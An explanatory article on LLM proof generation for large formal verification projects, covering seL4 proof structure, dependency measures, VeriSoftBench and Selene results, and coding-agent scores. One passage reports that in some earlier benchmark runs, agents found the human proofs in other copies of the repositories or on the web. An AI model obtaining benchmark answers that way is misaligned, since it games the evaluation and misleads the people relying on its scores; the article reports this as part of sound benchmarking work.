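# Why single-shot and retrieval-based LLM proof generation stalls on large, interdependent formal verification projects

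## Large verification projects and the ways a model is asked to prove things in them

Formal verification of software means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Tests can reveal bugs, but only a proof can show that none remain for any input the specification covers. In large projects, the proofs are many times longer than the program, and specialists spend years writing them by hand while a computer checks every line.

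Because computer-checkable proofs are text, researchers have asked large language models (LLMs) to write them. On large verified systems, they repeatedly found that the models proved the short lemmas and then levelled off, even with many attempts at each lemma. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) attributes this less to the models than to how people use them. Judging that explanation requires knowing what a proof in a real project relies on and what a model sees before writing one.

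### Proof assistants

A proof assistant, also called an interactive theorem prover, is a program in which people state definitions and theorems in a formal language and write proofs that the program checks. Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are the best known. A *lemma* is a statement with a checked proof, which later proofs may use. A theorem is logically the same, but people tend to use the word for results they want for their own sake. The lemmas and definitions that a proof uses are its *premises*.

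Almost everyone writes such a proof as a series of commands, called *tactics*, rather than as a chain of elementary inferences. After each tactic, the assistant displays the *proof state*, which consists of the remaining goals and the assumptions available for each. For example, a proof of "if A and B hold, then B and A hold" starts with the whole statement as its only goal. The first tactic moves "A and B" to the assumptions, which leaves "B and A" to prove. The second splits that into two goals, B and A, and the last proves each from the assumptions. The proof is then complete because no goals remain. In general, a proof is a path s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ, where s₀ comes from the statement, each arrow is a tactic, and sₙ has no goals left. The saved file contains only the list of tactics, called the *proof script*. The states exist only while the assistant runs the script, so a reader has to run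 it again to see them.

Tactics can be very powerful programs, and they may have bugs. Isabelle guards against these bugs with a design from the 1970s in which only a small core, the proof kernel (no relation to operating system kernels), can create a theorem. Every tactic has to go through the kernel for every inference, so a faulty tactic, or nonsense from a language model, ends in an error message or an unfinished goal. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, add that Isabelle can export a proof for a separate small program to check again. One of them, Heiser (2009), had already written on a mailing list, in *seL4 kernel is formally verified*, that the size of a proof measures the effort that went into it and has no bearing on its trustworthiness. Who or what wrote the proof has no bearing on its trustworthiness either. A wrong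 proof from a model wastes some checking time but does no other harm, which is a large part of the attraction of using models here.

Isabelle has placeholder commands such as `sorry`, which let an author leave a goal unproved, so experimenters have to exclude them. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts a proof as a success only if Isabelle accepts it without any placeholder. In addition, no checker can verify that a statement is the one its author ought to have proved. In most of the experiments, people wrote the statement and the model supplied only the proof, so this problem arises mainly when a model is allowed to edit the project's files.

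### seL4, its layers and its cost

Most of these experiments draw on seL4, an operating system microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can do arbitrary damage. A microkernel keeps that part as small as possible, which Klein and colleagues point out leaves its components highly interdependent. Programs running on seL4 hold *capabilities*, unforgeable tokens that each identify a kernel object, such as a thread or a stretch of memory, and the rights over it. The kernel keeps capabilities in slots, some in dedicated tables and some in *thread control blocks*, its records of individual threads.

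Isabelle contains three descriptions of the kernel, which differ, for example, in how they treat the scheduler, the part that decides which thread runs next. The *abstract specification* defines what the kernel does but not how, so its scheduler picks any runnable thread or the idle thread. In the *executable specification*, which a tool generates from a prototype written in Haskell, the scheduler searches a set of priority queues for a runnable thread. The third description is the C code itself, which Isabelle reads in together with a precise definition of what C programs mean, down to the layout of bytes in memory.

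*Refinement* proofs connect the levels. A lower level refines a higher one if the higher one allows everything the lower one can do. To prove this, Klein and colleagues fix a relation between the states of the two levels and show that whenever the lower level steps from a state s to a state s′, any higher-level state matching s can step to some state matching s′. The executable specification refines the abstract one and the C code refines the executable one, so the C code refines the abstract specification.

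Much of the work goes into *invariants*, properties that hold in every state the kernel can reach. If the scheduler keeps its queues as doubly linked lists, one invariant is that every back link points to the correct node. Proving this requires checking the functions that handle the queues and showing that no other pointer operation in the kernel corrupts the lists. A single function of the abstract specification may have dozens of lemmas of this kind, one for each invariant it must preserve. Invariant preservation accounts for about 80 percent of the properties in the design-level verification and about 80 percent of the effort in the first refinement step.

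The security proofs form the top layer. *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, proves bounds on what a program can write to (integrity) and on how authority can spread (authority confinement). A later proof of confidentiality shows that programs cannot learn what they are not authorised to learn. These properties carry over to the C code by refinement, so the integrity proof could work on the abstract specification alone and took seven person-months. The table matches the main proof directories described in the seL4 project's repository with the effort that Klein and colleagues report.

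| Directory | What its proofs establish | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| `invariant-abstract`, `refine` | The invariants hold, and the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| `crefine` | The C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
| `access-control` | Integrity and authority confinement | 0.6 |
| `infoflow` | Confidentiality | 3.4, nearly half of it for changes to the abstract specification |
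| `asmrefine` (with tools outside Isabelle) | The compiled binary does what the C code says | 2 |

Another 9 person-years went into general frameworks, tools and libraries. Including the specifications, the correctness proof took 20.5 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C when it was first verified in 2009, and that the proof covered 7,500 of them and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each verified line of code. By 2014 the proofs and specifications together had reached 480,000 lines, and they are still growing. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the seL4 proofs, finished functional correctness for a real-time configuration of the kernel in June 2026 and confidentiality for 64-bit Arm processors in August.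 This work has made the verified code unusually reliable, and the seL4 project knows of no functional correctness defect in it since 2009.

The number of lemmas is harder to pin down, because published counts measure different things. The figure circulating in 2009 was "more than 10k intermediate theorems", quoted by a correspondent in the mailing-list thread *seL4 kernel is formally verified*. Zhang, Lu and Duan (2024) counted 5,464 lemmas in *Selene*, the first benchmark to test language models on seL4, but they drew from eleven parts of the project and left out proofs of more than twenty lines and lemmas inside *locales*, Isabelle's device for theorems with shared parameters. He, Li and colleagues (2026) give a figure of about 20,000 theorems in the text of *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, but the dataset in their experiments, which aims to cover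 every theorem in the project, contains 29,125. Ahn and colleagues give more than 100,000 and don't say how they counted. Repetition may explain part of the gap, because the repository has proofs for Arm, RISC-V and Intel processors, and a tool called `crunch` proves routine invariant lemmas automatically. A count of everything for every processor would be much higher than a count of handwritten lemmas for one of them. This explanation of Ahn and colleagues' figure is a guess, though, and the published counts support only "tens of thousands".

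Isabelle organises this material into *theory files* and groups those on one topic into *sessions*. A theory file holds definitions and lemmas, and each lemma can use whatever precedes it in the file or is imported from other theory files. Isabelle checks a session and stores the result so that other sessions can build on it without repeating the work. seL4 has roughly one session for each major directory. AInvs, the session with the invariants of the abstract specification, builds on four others, including ASpec (the abstract specification itself) and Lib (general-purpose lemmas and tactics).

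This arrangement makes it slow to test thousands of machine-written proofs. According to Zhang, Lu and Duan, checking one new proof in the ordinary setup can take tens of minutes because so much around it needs rebuilding. They extracted each test lemma into its own small session, which reduced the time to minutes or seconds. In the session that connects the C code to the executable specification, He and colleagues found that a single proof step can take more than a minute.

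### One lemma up close

The lemma `cap_swap_valid_objs`, from the invariant proofs of the abstract specification, gives a fair idea of what a model has to write. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, two strong models of late 2025, failed on this lemma, which He and colleagues chose as their example of a common type.

The statement is a *Hoare triple*, written {P} C {Q}, which means that if the condition P holds before the program C runs, then Q holds after it. Here C is `cap_swap c a c′ b`, the kernel operation that exchanges the capability c in slot a with the capability c′ in slot b. Q is `valid_objs`. P consists of `valid_objs` and conditions on the two capabilities, including `tcb_cap_valid c b` and `tcb_cap_valid c′ a`. These two conditions pair each capability with the other's starting slot because the swap will move it there.

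He and colleagues describe `valid_objs` as the absence of dangling pointers, references to things that no longer exist, but the definition also requires every object in the kernel's memory to be valid, with a separate test for each kind of object. A thread control block is valid only if, among other conditions, all five of its capability slots hold valid capabilities and any communication endpoint the thread is waiting on exists. `tcb_cap_valid` allows any capability in two of those slots and only certain kinds in the other three. One of the restricted slots may hold only a master reply capability for that same thread, or be empty if the thread has halted. So the lemma means, roughly, that swapping two capabilities keeps the kernel's objects valid, provided that each capability is allowed in the slot it moves to.

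In essence, the human proof has three lines. The first is `apply (simp add: cap_swap_def)`. Here `simp`, Isabelle's general simplifier, replaces the name `cap_swap` with its definition, a short program that writes each capability into the other's slot and then updates the kernel's records of which capability derives from which.

The second line is the main part of the proof:

```
apply (wp set_cap_valid_objs | simp split del: if_split)+
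```

It relies mainly on `wp`, a tactic the seL4 team built for its own proofs. The letters stand for "weakest precondition", the least one has to assume beforehand for Q to hold afterwards. `wp` starts from Q and works backwards through the program, one command at a time. For each command, it looks up an already proved lemma that gives the condition needed before the command for the current target to hold after it. That condition becomes the target for the preceding command. The last commands of `cap_swap` only change the derivation records, so `valid_objs` remains the target, unchanged, as `wp` moves back past them to the two writes. By the lemma `set_cap_valid_objs`, writing a capability into a slot preserves `valid_objs` if the capability is valid and suits the slot. The crossed conditions in P come from this requirement. When `wp` reaches the start of the program, the remaining step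 is to show that P implies the condition it has worked out.

The bar between the two tactics means "try the first, and if it fails, the second", and the plus sign means "repeat until nothing changes". `wp` and `simp` therefore alternate, with `wp` producing conditions and `simp` simplifying them so that `wp` can continue. `split del: if_split` stops `simp` from breaking the goal into separate cases at every "if". The third line, `done`, confirms that no goal is left.

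Someone from outside the project can read all three lines without knowing why they work. `wp` uses a large set of lemmas that seL4 developers have marked for it, but the script names only one lemma for it to use. One marked lemma, in General Dynamics C4 Systems' *CSpaceInvPre_AI* (2014), a theory file from the project, establishes that a property P holds of the kernel's map of capabilities after a write if, before the write, P held of the map with that one entry changed. The proof of `cap_swap_valid_objs` needs other lemmas of this sort to turn the conditions for the second write into conditions that must hold before the first, and the script mentions none of them. It also shows no intermediate goals. The proof can be this short because earlier lemmas have dealt with the contents of `valid_objs`, so the script does not need to unfold it.

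This is the *procedural* style, which lists commands and leaves out intermediate results. A *declarative* proof instead states each intermediate result before proving it, much as a mathematics textbook does. Of the 5,464 lemmas that Zhang, Lu and Duan collected, 5,419 have procedural proofs. According to He and colleagues, this is a main reason models learn little from reading seL4 scripts, because the text omits the proof states, which hold most of the meaning.

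### Five ways to use a model

In *single-shot generation*, the model receives the statement of a lemma, usually with a few sample proofs to show the format, and returns a complete script. Isabelle checks only the finished script, and the model never sees a proof state. Zhang, Lu and Duan tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 this way. The 2026 system of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also writes the whole proof at once, but its prompt includes relevant lemmas and definitions, and its model was trained on explanations of how each step changes the proof state. The model has to infer the proof states that Isabelle would have displayed.

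*Repeated sampling* runs single-shot generation many times on the same prompt. The model's output is partly random, so the proofs differ, and only one has to pass. Researchers report the result as pass@k, the share of lemmas for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The attempts are independent, so a later attempt doesn't use any information from earlier failures.

In *retrieval*, a search program looks through the project for lemmas or finished proofs that may help and adds them to the prompt before the model writes anything. The common, shallow form searches by textual similarity. It may count shared words or compare *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar texts get similar lists. It does not follow a definition to the definitions it depends on, or account for how the goal will change over the next few tactics.

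In *step-by-step search* the model proposes one tactic at a time. The proof assistant runs it and returns the new proof state or an error, which the model uses to propose the next tactic. The model therefore doesn't have to predict the state that a tactic such as `wp` will leave. Usually the program requests several candidates at each state and keeps a tree of the results, so that it can abandon an unproductive branch and return to a better one. He and colleagues built a system of this type, as did Ahn and colleagues, who combine the search with retrieval by the shape of proof states.

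A *coding agent* is a model running in a loop with tools. It can search the repository, open the file that defines `cap_swap`, try a proof, read the error message, write an auxiliary lemma and try again. The agent fetches what it needs as it works, so nobody decides in advance what goes into its prompt. By 2026, such agents had proved whole libraries.

Real systems mix these methods. A program may retrieve lemmas, sample fifty whole proofs, and feed the error messages back to the model for one more round. It is useful to distinguish systems by what new information, if any, the model receives between starting its first attempt and producing its final proof.

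### The claim

In April 2026 Ahn and colleagues argued that most existing methods amount to single-shot generation or shallow retrieval, with repeated sampling to pile up successes. Such methods, they wrote, work to some extent while the context of a proof is small, and soon struggle with operating systems, microkernels and verified compilers. They do not set the argument out in steps, but it rests on four premises:

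1. Proofs in large projects depend on facts scattered over many files and layers of abstraction.
2. A model that writes a proof in one attempt cannot take account of those facts.
3. More attempts from the same prompt add no information.
4. Retrieval by textual likeness does not supply what is missing.

If all four hold, a better model used in the same way should still stall. Ahn and colleagues suggest that improving the models may not be enough, citing success rates that often stay below 30 percent for mid-level lemmas in seL4 and in FSCQ, a verified file system, "even when using state-of-the-art models". The experiments behind that figure used models including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were no longer state of the art by April 2026. The low success rates are consistent with a limit in the method, but a limit in the models of 2023 and 2024 would also have produced them.

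The premises also differ more than listing them together suggests. The premise that proofs depend on scattered facts is a claim about the projects that one can check by counting. But a proof can depend on a fact that its author didn't have to know. The proof of `cap_swap_valid_objs` depends on a great many lemmas, but its author had to name only one of them, along with one definition.

"Cannot take account" is ambiguous, because the model may lack the facts or may have them in the prompt and fail to use them. It may also have learned them in training, since the seL4 proofs are public and could well be in its training data. More attempts add no new information about the project, but a guess at a lemma's name can still be correct on the twentieth try. The fourth premise is the easiest to test directly, because an experimenter can put the facts the human proof uses into the prompt. If the model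 then succeeds, retrieval was the bottleneck, but if it still fails, missing facts cannot be the whole explanation.

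## How far one proof depends on the rest of the project

The first premise of Ahn and colleagues' argument is that proofs rely on scattered facts. Measuring how much they do requires an exact rule for what one item relies on.

### Four measures

*Proof Perplexity* (2026) defines dependency for Lean by the names that occur in the compiled code. An item d′ is a *direct dependency* of d if the name of d′ appears in the statement of d or in its proof, or, when d is a definition, in its body. The *transitive dependencies* of d are its direct dependencies, their direct dependencies, and so on until nothing new turns up. *Dependency depth* is the length of the longest chain beneath d:

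depth(d) = 0 if d has no dependencies, and otherwise 1 + the largest depth among its direct dependencies.

*Proof length*, the number of lines or tactics in the proof script, ignores dependencies altogether.

Suppose a small project verifies a printer queue. It has three kinds of item, listed here with the names each one uses:

```
job             definition   uses nothing else in the project
queue           definition   uses job
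no_repeats      definition   uses queue
cancel          definition   uses queue
cancel_sublist  lemma        uses cancel
cancel_ok       theorem      uses no_repeats, cancel, cancel_sublist
```

The theorem `cancel_ok` means that if no job appears twice in a queue, the same holds after someone cancels a job. The lemma `cancel_sublist` means that cancelling can remove jobs but cannot add or reorder them. With that lemma, the proof of `cancel_ok` might take two lines. The theorem has three direct dependencies and five transitive ones, which include those three plus `queue` and `job`. Its depth is 4, along the chain `cancel_sublist`, `cancel`, `queue`, `job`.

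These numbers can vary independently. A theorem that named five unrelated definitions would also have five transitive dependencies, but a depth of 1. If the author had proved `cancel_sublist` inside the proof of `cancel_ok`, the proof might be ten lines long, with two direct dependencies, four transitive ones and a depth of 3. So splitting a long proof into lemmas, which is good practice, makes the proof shorter and its dependencies deeper.

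As with `cap_swap_valid_objs`, a proof can gain dependencies without its author needing to know more. If the proof of `cancel_sublist` relied on one more lemma about lists, `cancel_ok` would gain a sixth transitive dependency, but its author would have nothing more to learn. Changes can still affect a whole chain of proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes how a lemma at the bottom may turn out to need extra machinery, which people then have to work into every theorem that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

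Published counts also vary with what they include. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026), a study of Lean's main mathematics library, counts items that Lean inserts automatically when it compiles a proof. By that rule, `queue` would also be a direct dependency of `cancel_ok`, because Lean records the type of every variable. Counting library items makes a bigger difference. In *FormaTheoria* (2026), a Lean project on the theory of finite groups, it raises the average number of direct dependencies per item from about 6.1 to 19.3. None of these counts shows how a proof uses its premises. *Compression is all you need* (2026) points out that two proofs that apply the same lemmas the same number of times, but in different ways, can look identical in a dependency graph.

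### Dependencies in 23 Lean projects

*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such dependencies cause trouble for language models. It contains 500 theorems from 23 public Lean repositories that verify compilers, type systems, cryptographic protocols and similar software. seL4 is not included because its proofs are in Isabelle.

A theorem qualified only if its human proof and the proofs of all the lemmas it depends on contained no placeholders, and if its file compiled with the target proof removed. Xin and colleagues dropped theorems that Lean's standard automation can prove alone and those that refer to no definition from the project. They then chose 500 of the rest to balance subject area, human proof length and the number of project items the proof uses. On average, they took about a tenth of each repository's eligible theorems.

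For comparison, they measured two other Lean benchmarks. Verina contains small programming exercises with specifications to prove, and PutnamBench contains problems from the Putnam undergraduate mathematics competition. The table gives the average number of dependencies per theorem.

| Benchmark | Project, direct | Project, transitive | Library, direct | Library, transitive | Theorems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
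| VeriSoftBench | 11.6 | 37.9 | 2.3 | 11.2 | 500 |
| Verina | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 189 |
| PutnamBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 662 |

A Putnam problem needs nothing beyond the library, and a Verina exercise needs about three definitions of its own. A typical theorem in the 23 repositories refers directly to about a dozen project items and depends on more than three times as many in total. Roughly half of these theorems have a dependency depth of 5 or more, and about a tenth have a depth above 12.

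The project columns leave out items from the theorem's own file. The average total on the VeriSoftBench website is higher, at 68 transitive dependencies, with a maximum of 480. For two repositories, Xin and colleagues list fewer transitive than direct project dependencies, which is impossible under the definition above, so the two columns probably follow slightly different rules. But the difference from the other benchmarks is far too large for this inconsistency to matter, and it supports the claim about scattered facts, at least for these theorems. They are not an average sample, because Xin and colleagues deliberately favoured theorems with deep dependencies.

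### What the models received, and how they did

Xin and colleagues tested each general-purpose model with two kinds of prompt. Both contained the target theorem, the library imports and the earlier part of the theorem's file, with the lemmas removed. The *curated* prompt, an oracle context, added the definitions and lemmas from other files that appear in the human proof, along with the definitions those depend on. The *full-repository* prompt instead added the definitions and lemma statements from every file in the project. When these did not fit, the researchers put the curated items in first and filled the remaining space with others, so the relevant items were always included. Neither prompt included the proofs of the lemmas.

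For each theorem, the model wrote eight proofs. If Lean rejected one, the model had up to three rounds to repair it using the error messages and the current proof state. It could therefore submit up to 32 proofs per theorem, and only one had to pass. The model had more help than in single-shot generation because the feedback showed where a proof went wrong, but it still couldn't search the project for anything missing from the prompt.

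| Model | Curated context | Full repository |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 5.6% | 5.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are general models from the same period as Gemini 3 Pro. Goedel-Prover-V2 is a smaller open model specialised in Lean proofs, and it had eight attempts but no repair rounds. Its low score suggests that skill at formal mathematics transfers poorly to software projects, although Xin and colleagues note that they did not isolate the reason.

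### Does depth make a theorem harder?

For Gemini 3 Pro, they also broke the results down by dependency depth and by the size of the repository.

| Theorems | Curated context | Full repository |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 1–3 | 38.0% | 32.6% |
| Depth 4–6 | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| Depth 7 or more | 21.1% | 15.6% |
| 21 ordinary repositories (381 theorems) | 47.6% | 43.7% |
| 2 very large repositories (119 theorems) | 17.6% | 10.9% |

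Success falls with depth under both conditions. The success rates in all three depth bands are below the model's overall rate of 41.0 percent, which can't happen if they cover the same 500 theorems in the same run. The bands can be compared with one another, but not with the overall rate. In Xin and colleagues' figures, the gap between the two conditions falls from 5.4 points to 2.0 and then rises to 5.5 as depth increases, although they write that it widens with depth.

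They then calculated Spearman correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. With the full repository in the prompt, success had a correlation of −0.356 with depth, −0.337 with the total number of transitive dependencies, −0.254 with the length of the human proof, and weaker than −0.19 with the direct counts. Depth therefore predicts failure better than the other measures, but only moderately well. It accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in ranked outcomes (0.356² ≈ 0.13).

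Differences between projects account for part of even this correlation. When Xin and colleagues adjusted for which repository a theorem came from, the correlation with depth shrank to −0.208, which is still far too large to be chance. The connection is loose across individual repositories. Theorems in capless-lean, which formalises a type system, have the most transitive project dependencies, 91.0 on average, yet the best model proved 51.7 percent of the theorems with curated context. In lean-mlir, which verifies compiler transformations, theorems have 51.3 such dependencies on average, and the success rate was 10.2 percent.

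This evidence doesn't prove that depth causes failure, because deep theorems tend to differ from shallow ones in other ways, such as the size of their statements. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, examined 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and two other large Isabelle developments. They found that proof size grows with the square of statement size, so doubling the statement roughly quadruples the proof. The complexity of a property may therefore explain why a theorem about it has deep dependencies, a long proof and a low success rate. Xin and colleagues argue that dependencies capture difficulty beyond proof length, because they correlate more strongly with failure than proof length does. Establishing this would require comparing theorems with proofs of equal length, and Xin and colleagues report no such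 comparison.

The amount of text the model has to read isn't the main reason it struggles with theorems from the two very large repositories. Their full text averages 2.9 million *tokens* (the word fragments that models read), far more than fits into a prompt. But the curated prompts for these projects average 6,339 tokens, only slightly more than the 5,407 for ordinary projects, and the success rate is still 30 points lower.

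### Having the right premises and being able to use them

The curated condition was meant to show whether a model fails because it lacks premises or because it cannot use them. Gemini 3 Pro had the relevant items from other files in a short prompt and still failed on 59 percent of the theorems. Better search through those files would not have prevented these failures, because the prompt already contained what a search would need to find.

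The small gap between the two conditions supports the same conclusion. Replacing the curated items with the whole repository lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by only 6.2 points. Both prompts contained the relevant items, so this gap measures the effect of distraction, not the effect of a missing premise. The extra material may even have helped at times. For example, one target theorem about 32-bit numbers has a nearly identical 64-bit version, which the curated prompt omits because the human proof does not use it. A model given the whole repository can use that version as a pattern.

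The curated prompt was not a complete oracle, however, because it left out the lemmas that precede the theorem in its own file. The benchmark's website lists an average of 5.4 same-file lemmas per theorem. A second experiment showed how much they matter. Aristotle, a specialised proving system from the company Harmonic, can only work inside a compiled project, so Xin and colleagues prepared 100 theorems from compatible repositories and left the statements of the preceding lemmas in place. Aristotle proved 69 percent of these and Gemini 3 Pro, given the same statements, 65 percent. When Xin and colleagues took the statements away again and used the ordinary full-repository prompt, Gemini 3 Pro dropped to 41 percent. (This matches its 41.0 percent on the full benchmark only by coincidence, since both the theorems and the prompts were different.)

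A few nearby lemmas thus made a 24-point difference, probably because their statements show how the author broke the problem up. People often write the lemmas just above a theorem as steps towards it, as `cancel_sublist` is a step towards `cancel_ok`. Without them, a model has to come up with suitable intermediate results and prove those too, which the prompt allowed it to do.

This changes what the 59 percent means. Some of those failures came from missing premises that a better search of other files could not have found. The inability to use premises is measured more cleanly by the 35 percent of the smaller set that Gemini 3 Pro failed to prove when its prompt included both the nearby lemmas and the relevant items from other files.

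For 49 percent of the theorems that Gemini 3 Pro failed to prove with curated context, the first error was an unknown name. Xin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can't accurately recall names from the prompt. The model may also have made up a name for a helper lemma that the proof needed but that didn't exist.

### Later results with coding agents

The original comparison covers one theorem at a time, with its statement fixed in advance. It did not require choosing a specification or designing lemmas to serve several theorems, and none of the general-purpose models could choose which files to read. The repositories are public, so some of the proofs may have been in the models' training data.

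Coding agents soon overtook the published scores on the 100-theorem set. In May 2026, Logical Intelligence reported 94 percent for its Aleph prover in *Aleph Prover Tops Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026). By October, general-purpose agents were doing about as well or better without any special tools for Lean. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 5 proved 99 or 100 of the theorems, depending on how much effort the model was set to spend, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol proved 93 or 97.

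These scores are best compared with Gemini 3 Pro's 65 percent, because the agents could also see the preceding lemmas. But both the models and the way of using them had changed since then, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Comparing two agent programs that use the same model is more informative. With GPT-5.6 Sol at the same low effort setting, Codex proved 93 theorems and OpenCode only 67, so the program around the model evidently matters a great deal.

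The smaller set is easier and less varied than the full benchmark. Almost half of its theorems come from a single project on cryptographic circuits, only five come from the very large repository ArkLib, and none come from lean-mlir. Lwin did not run all 500 theorems. An audit showed that proofs of twelve of the 100 theorems can rest on lemmas with questionable assumptions, including placeholders that the selection rules should have excluded. The agents did not introduce these assumptions, and the human proofs have the same problem. Rejecting every proof that relies on them lowers the scores of Claude Code and Codex to between 82 and 89.

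Leaks were a more serious threat. In some earlier runs, agents had found the human proofs in other copies of the repositories or on the web. Lwin removed the proofs from the agents' copies and restricted their file and network access, but a model may still have seen the proofs in training.

An experiment from November 2026 comes closer to testing cause. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VeriBase*, gave Claude Code 100 theorems from the benchmark, a different selection from Lwin's, and removed the supporting lemmas that people had written for them. Run with three different models, the agent proved an average of 56.3 percent of the theorems within half an hour each. The average rose to 77.0 percent when the agent had a library of lemmas that another agent had extracted from its own proofs of 183 other theorems in the benchmark. With one of the models, GLM 5.2, the agent proved 62 percent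 without supporting lemmas, 81 percent with the machine-made library and 84 percent with the original lemmas. Only the available lemmas changed, so they probably account for most of the difference. But even without them, the agent proved more than half of the theorems on average, which Gemini 3 Pro had not done with a fixed prompt.

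## Writing a whole proof in one attempt

The models in Xin and colleagues' comparison could use error messages to repair a rejected proof, but in the first experiments on seL4, published in 2024, models usually did not get these messages.

### What the model has to guess

Zhang, Lu and Duan illustrate the procedural style with an seL4 lemma about `unbind_notification`, a kernel operation that detaches a thread from an object through which it receives signals. The third line of the human proof begins with `case_tac ntfnptra`, which splits the goal into cases according to the value of the variable `ntfnptra`. The lemma's statement contains `ntfnptr` but not `ntfnptra`, because Isabelle adds a letter when a tactic introduces a second variable whose name is already in use. The person who wrote the proof could see the new name on the screen, but a model that writes the whole script at once has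 to predict that another variable will appear, what the source code calls it, and that Isabelle will rename it.

Most lines of a script depend on earlier lines in a similar way. A model that has seen a definition can predict the effect of unfolding it fairly easily. The effect of `wp` is much harder to predict because it depends on which of the many marked lemmas the tactic picks.

A model that writes a whole proof in one attempt gets no sign when it loses track of the goal. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) includes a failed Rocq proof in which GPT-4o mini repeats the same tactic. A person working interactively would have seen whether the tactic was still changing the goal.

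A small error can also make the whole proof fail. If a script names a lemma that doesn't exist, Isabelle reports an undefined fact and rejects the proof, even if the rest is correct. For one lemma in *Selene*, the human proof is `by simp`, while GPT-4 wrote `by (clarsimp simp: internal_state_if_def)`. This failed because Isabelle could not find the definition `internal_state_if_def`. Without that name, the proof would probably have worked, since `clarsimp` does everything `simp` does and a little more.

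### The arithmetic of long proofs

Suppose a proof has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. The whole proof is then right with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.8, that is about 11 percent for 10 steps and 0.12 percent for 30.

| Chance of getting a step right | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 51% | 11% | 0.12% |
| 0.90 | 73% | 35% | 4.2% |
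| 0.95 | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 90% | 74% |

This would explain why models prove the short lemmas and fail on the long ones. But it does not support the view that a better model used in the same way would still stall. Raising q from 0.8 to 0.99 raises the chance of completing a 30-step proof from about one in 800 to about three in four. By this calculation, single-shot generation always fails beyond some length, but that length grows quickly as the model improves.

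The formula is only a rough guide, because the steps of a proof are not independent. If a model gets every step right in half of a project and 60 percent of steps right in the other half, its average is still 0.8, but it proves about 50 percent of the ten-step lemmas instead of the 11 percent the formula predicts. Real projects are probably mixtures of this kind, so success should fall more slowly with length than the formula predicts from the average.

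A theorem usually has many proofs, so it is also unclear which steps count as "right". Of the 341 seL4 proofs that Isabelle accepted from the 2026 model of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 93.55 percent differ from the human version. A step that no person took can still be good if the model can finish the proof from there. The number of steps, n, is not fixed either, since one powerful tactic may replace several weaker ones. Like the uneven knowledge in the example above, these facts give a model a better chance than qⁿ suggests of proving theorems whose human proofs are long.

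Most seL4 proofs are short. Of the 29,125 lemmas that Lin, Cao and colleagues (2024) extracted from the project for *FVEL*, 12,089 have one-step proofs and 12,957 have proofs of 2 to 10 steps, though the longest proof has 963. A model with a q of 0.95 would do well on most of these lemmas, but the models of 2024 were far below that level.

### GPT-4 on seL4

*Selene* sorts its procedural lemmas into three levels by the length of the human proof and groups the declarative ones separately. Zhang, Lu and Duan sampled randomly from each level and took all 45 declarative lemmas. They discarded the lemmas that failed to check in their isolated sessions, which left 360, and used 20 of these as sample proofs for the prompts.

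The prompt described the model as an experienced programmer who knew Isabelle and seL4 very well, then gave five lemmas from the same group with their proofs, followed by the statement to prove. In the basic test, the prompt omitted the definitions and lemmas that the target depended on, so GPT-4 had to rely on its training for, say, the meaning of `valid_objs` and the existing lemmas about it. A proof counted as a failure if it contained a placeholder, ran past 2,048 tokens or took Isabelle more than ten minutes to check.

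| Group | Human proof | Lemmas tested | GPT-4, one attempt | GPT-4, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 line | 139 | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| P2 | 2–6 lines | 104 | 7.7% | 12.5% |
| P3 | 7–20 lines | 59 | 0% | 1.7% |
| D | Declarative, mostly 7–20 lines | 38 | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| All | | 340 | 20.6% | 27.1% |

GPT-3.5-turbo proved about 12 percent of the lemmas at the first attempt.

Zhang, Lu and Duan report each group separately, and the bottom row comes from adding the groups up. These totals explain why later papers cite different success rates from *Selene*. He and colleagues give GPT-4's rate as 20 percent, which matches the total for one attempt, while Zhang, Zhang and colleagues give 27.06 percent, which matches the total for five. He and colleagues also describe the benchmark as limited to proofs of length one to five, but it includes proofs of up to twenty lines.

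The drop from P1 to P3 is about what qⁿ predicts. If q is 0.417, the success rate for one-line proofs, the formula gives 7.3 percent for three lines and 0.2 percent for seven. This is weak evidence that errors accumulate, because lemmas with longer proofs also tend to have more complicated statements, as Matichuk and colleagues found. More importantly, GPT-4 failed on 58 percent of the lemmas that a person had proved in one line, where errors have little chance to accumulate. Undefined names caused about 40 percent of its first-attempt failures across all groups, which is unsurprising given how little of the project the prompt contained. Most of the other failures came from tactics that did not apply or that left goals unproved.

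Zhang, Lu and Duan also gave GPT-4 a second attempt when Isabelle rejected a proof, sending it the error message and asking for a new proof. As a control, they repeated the experiment without the error message and only asked the model to try again.
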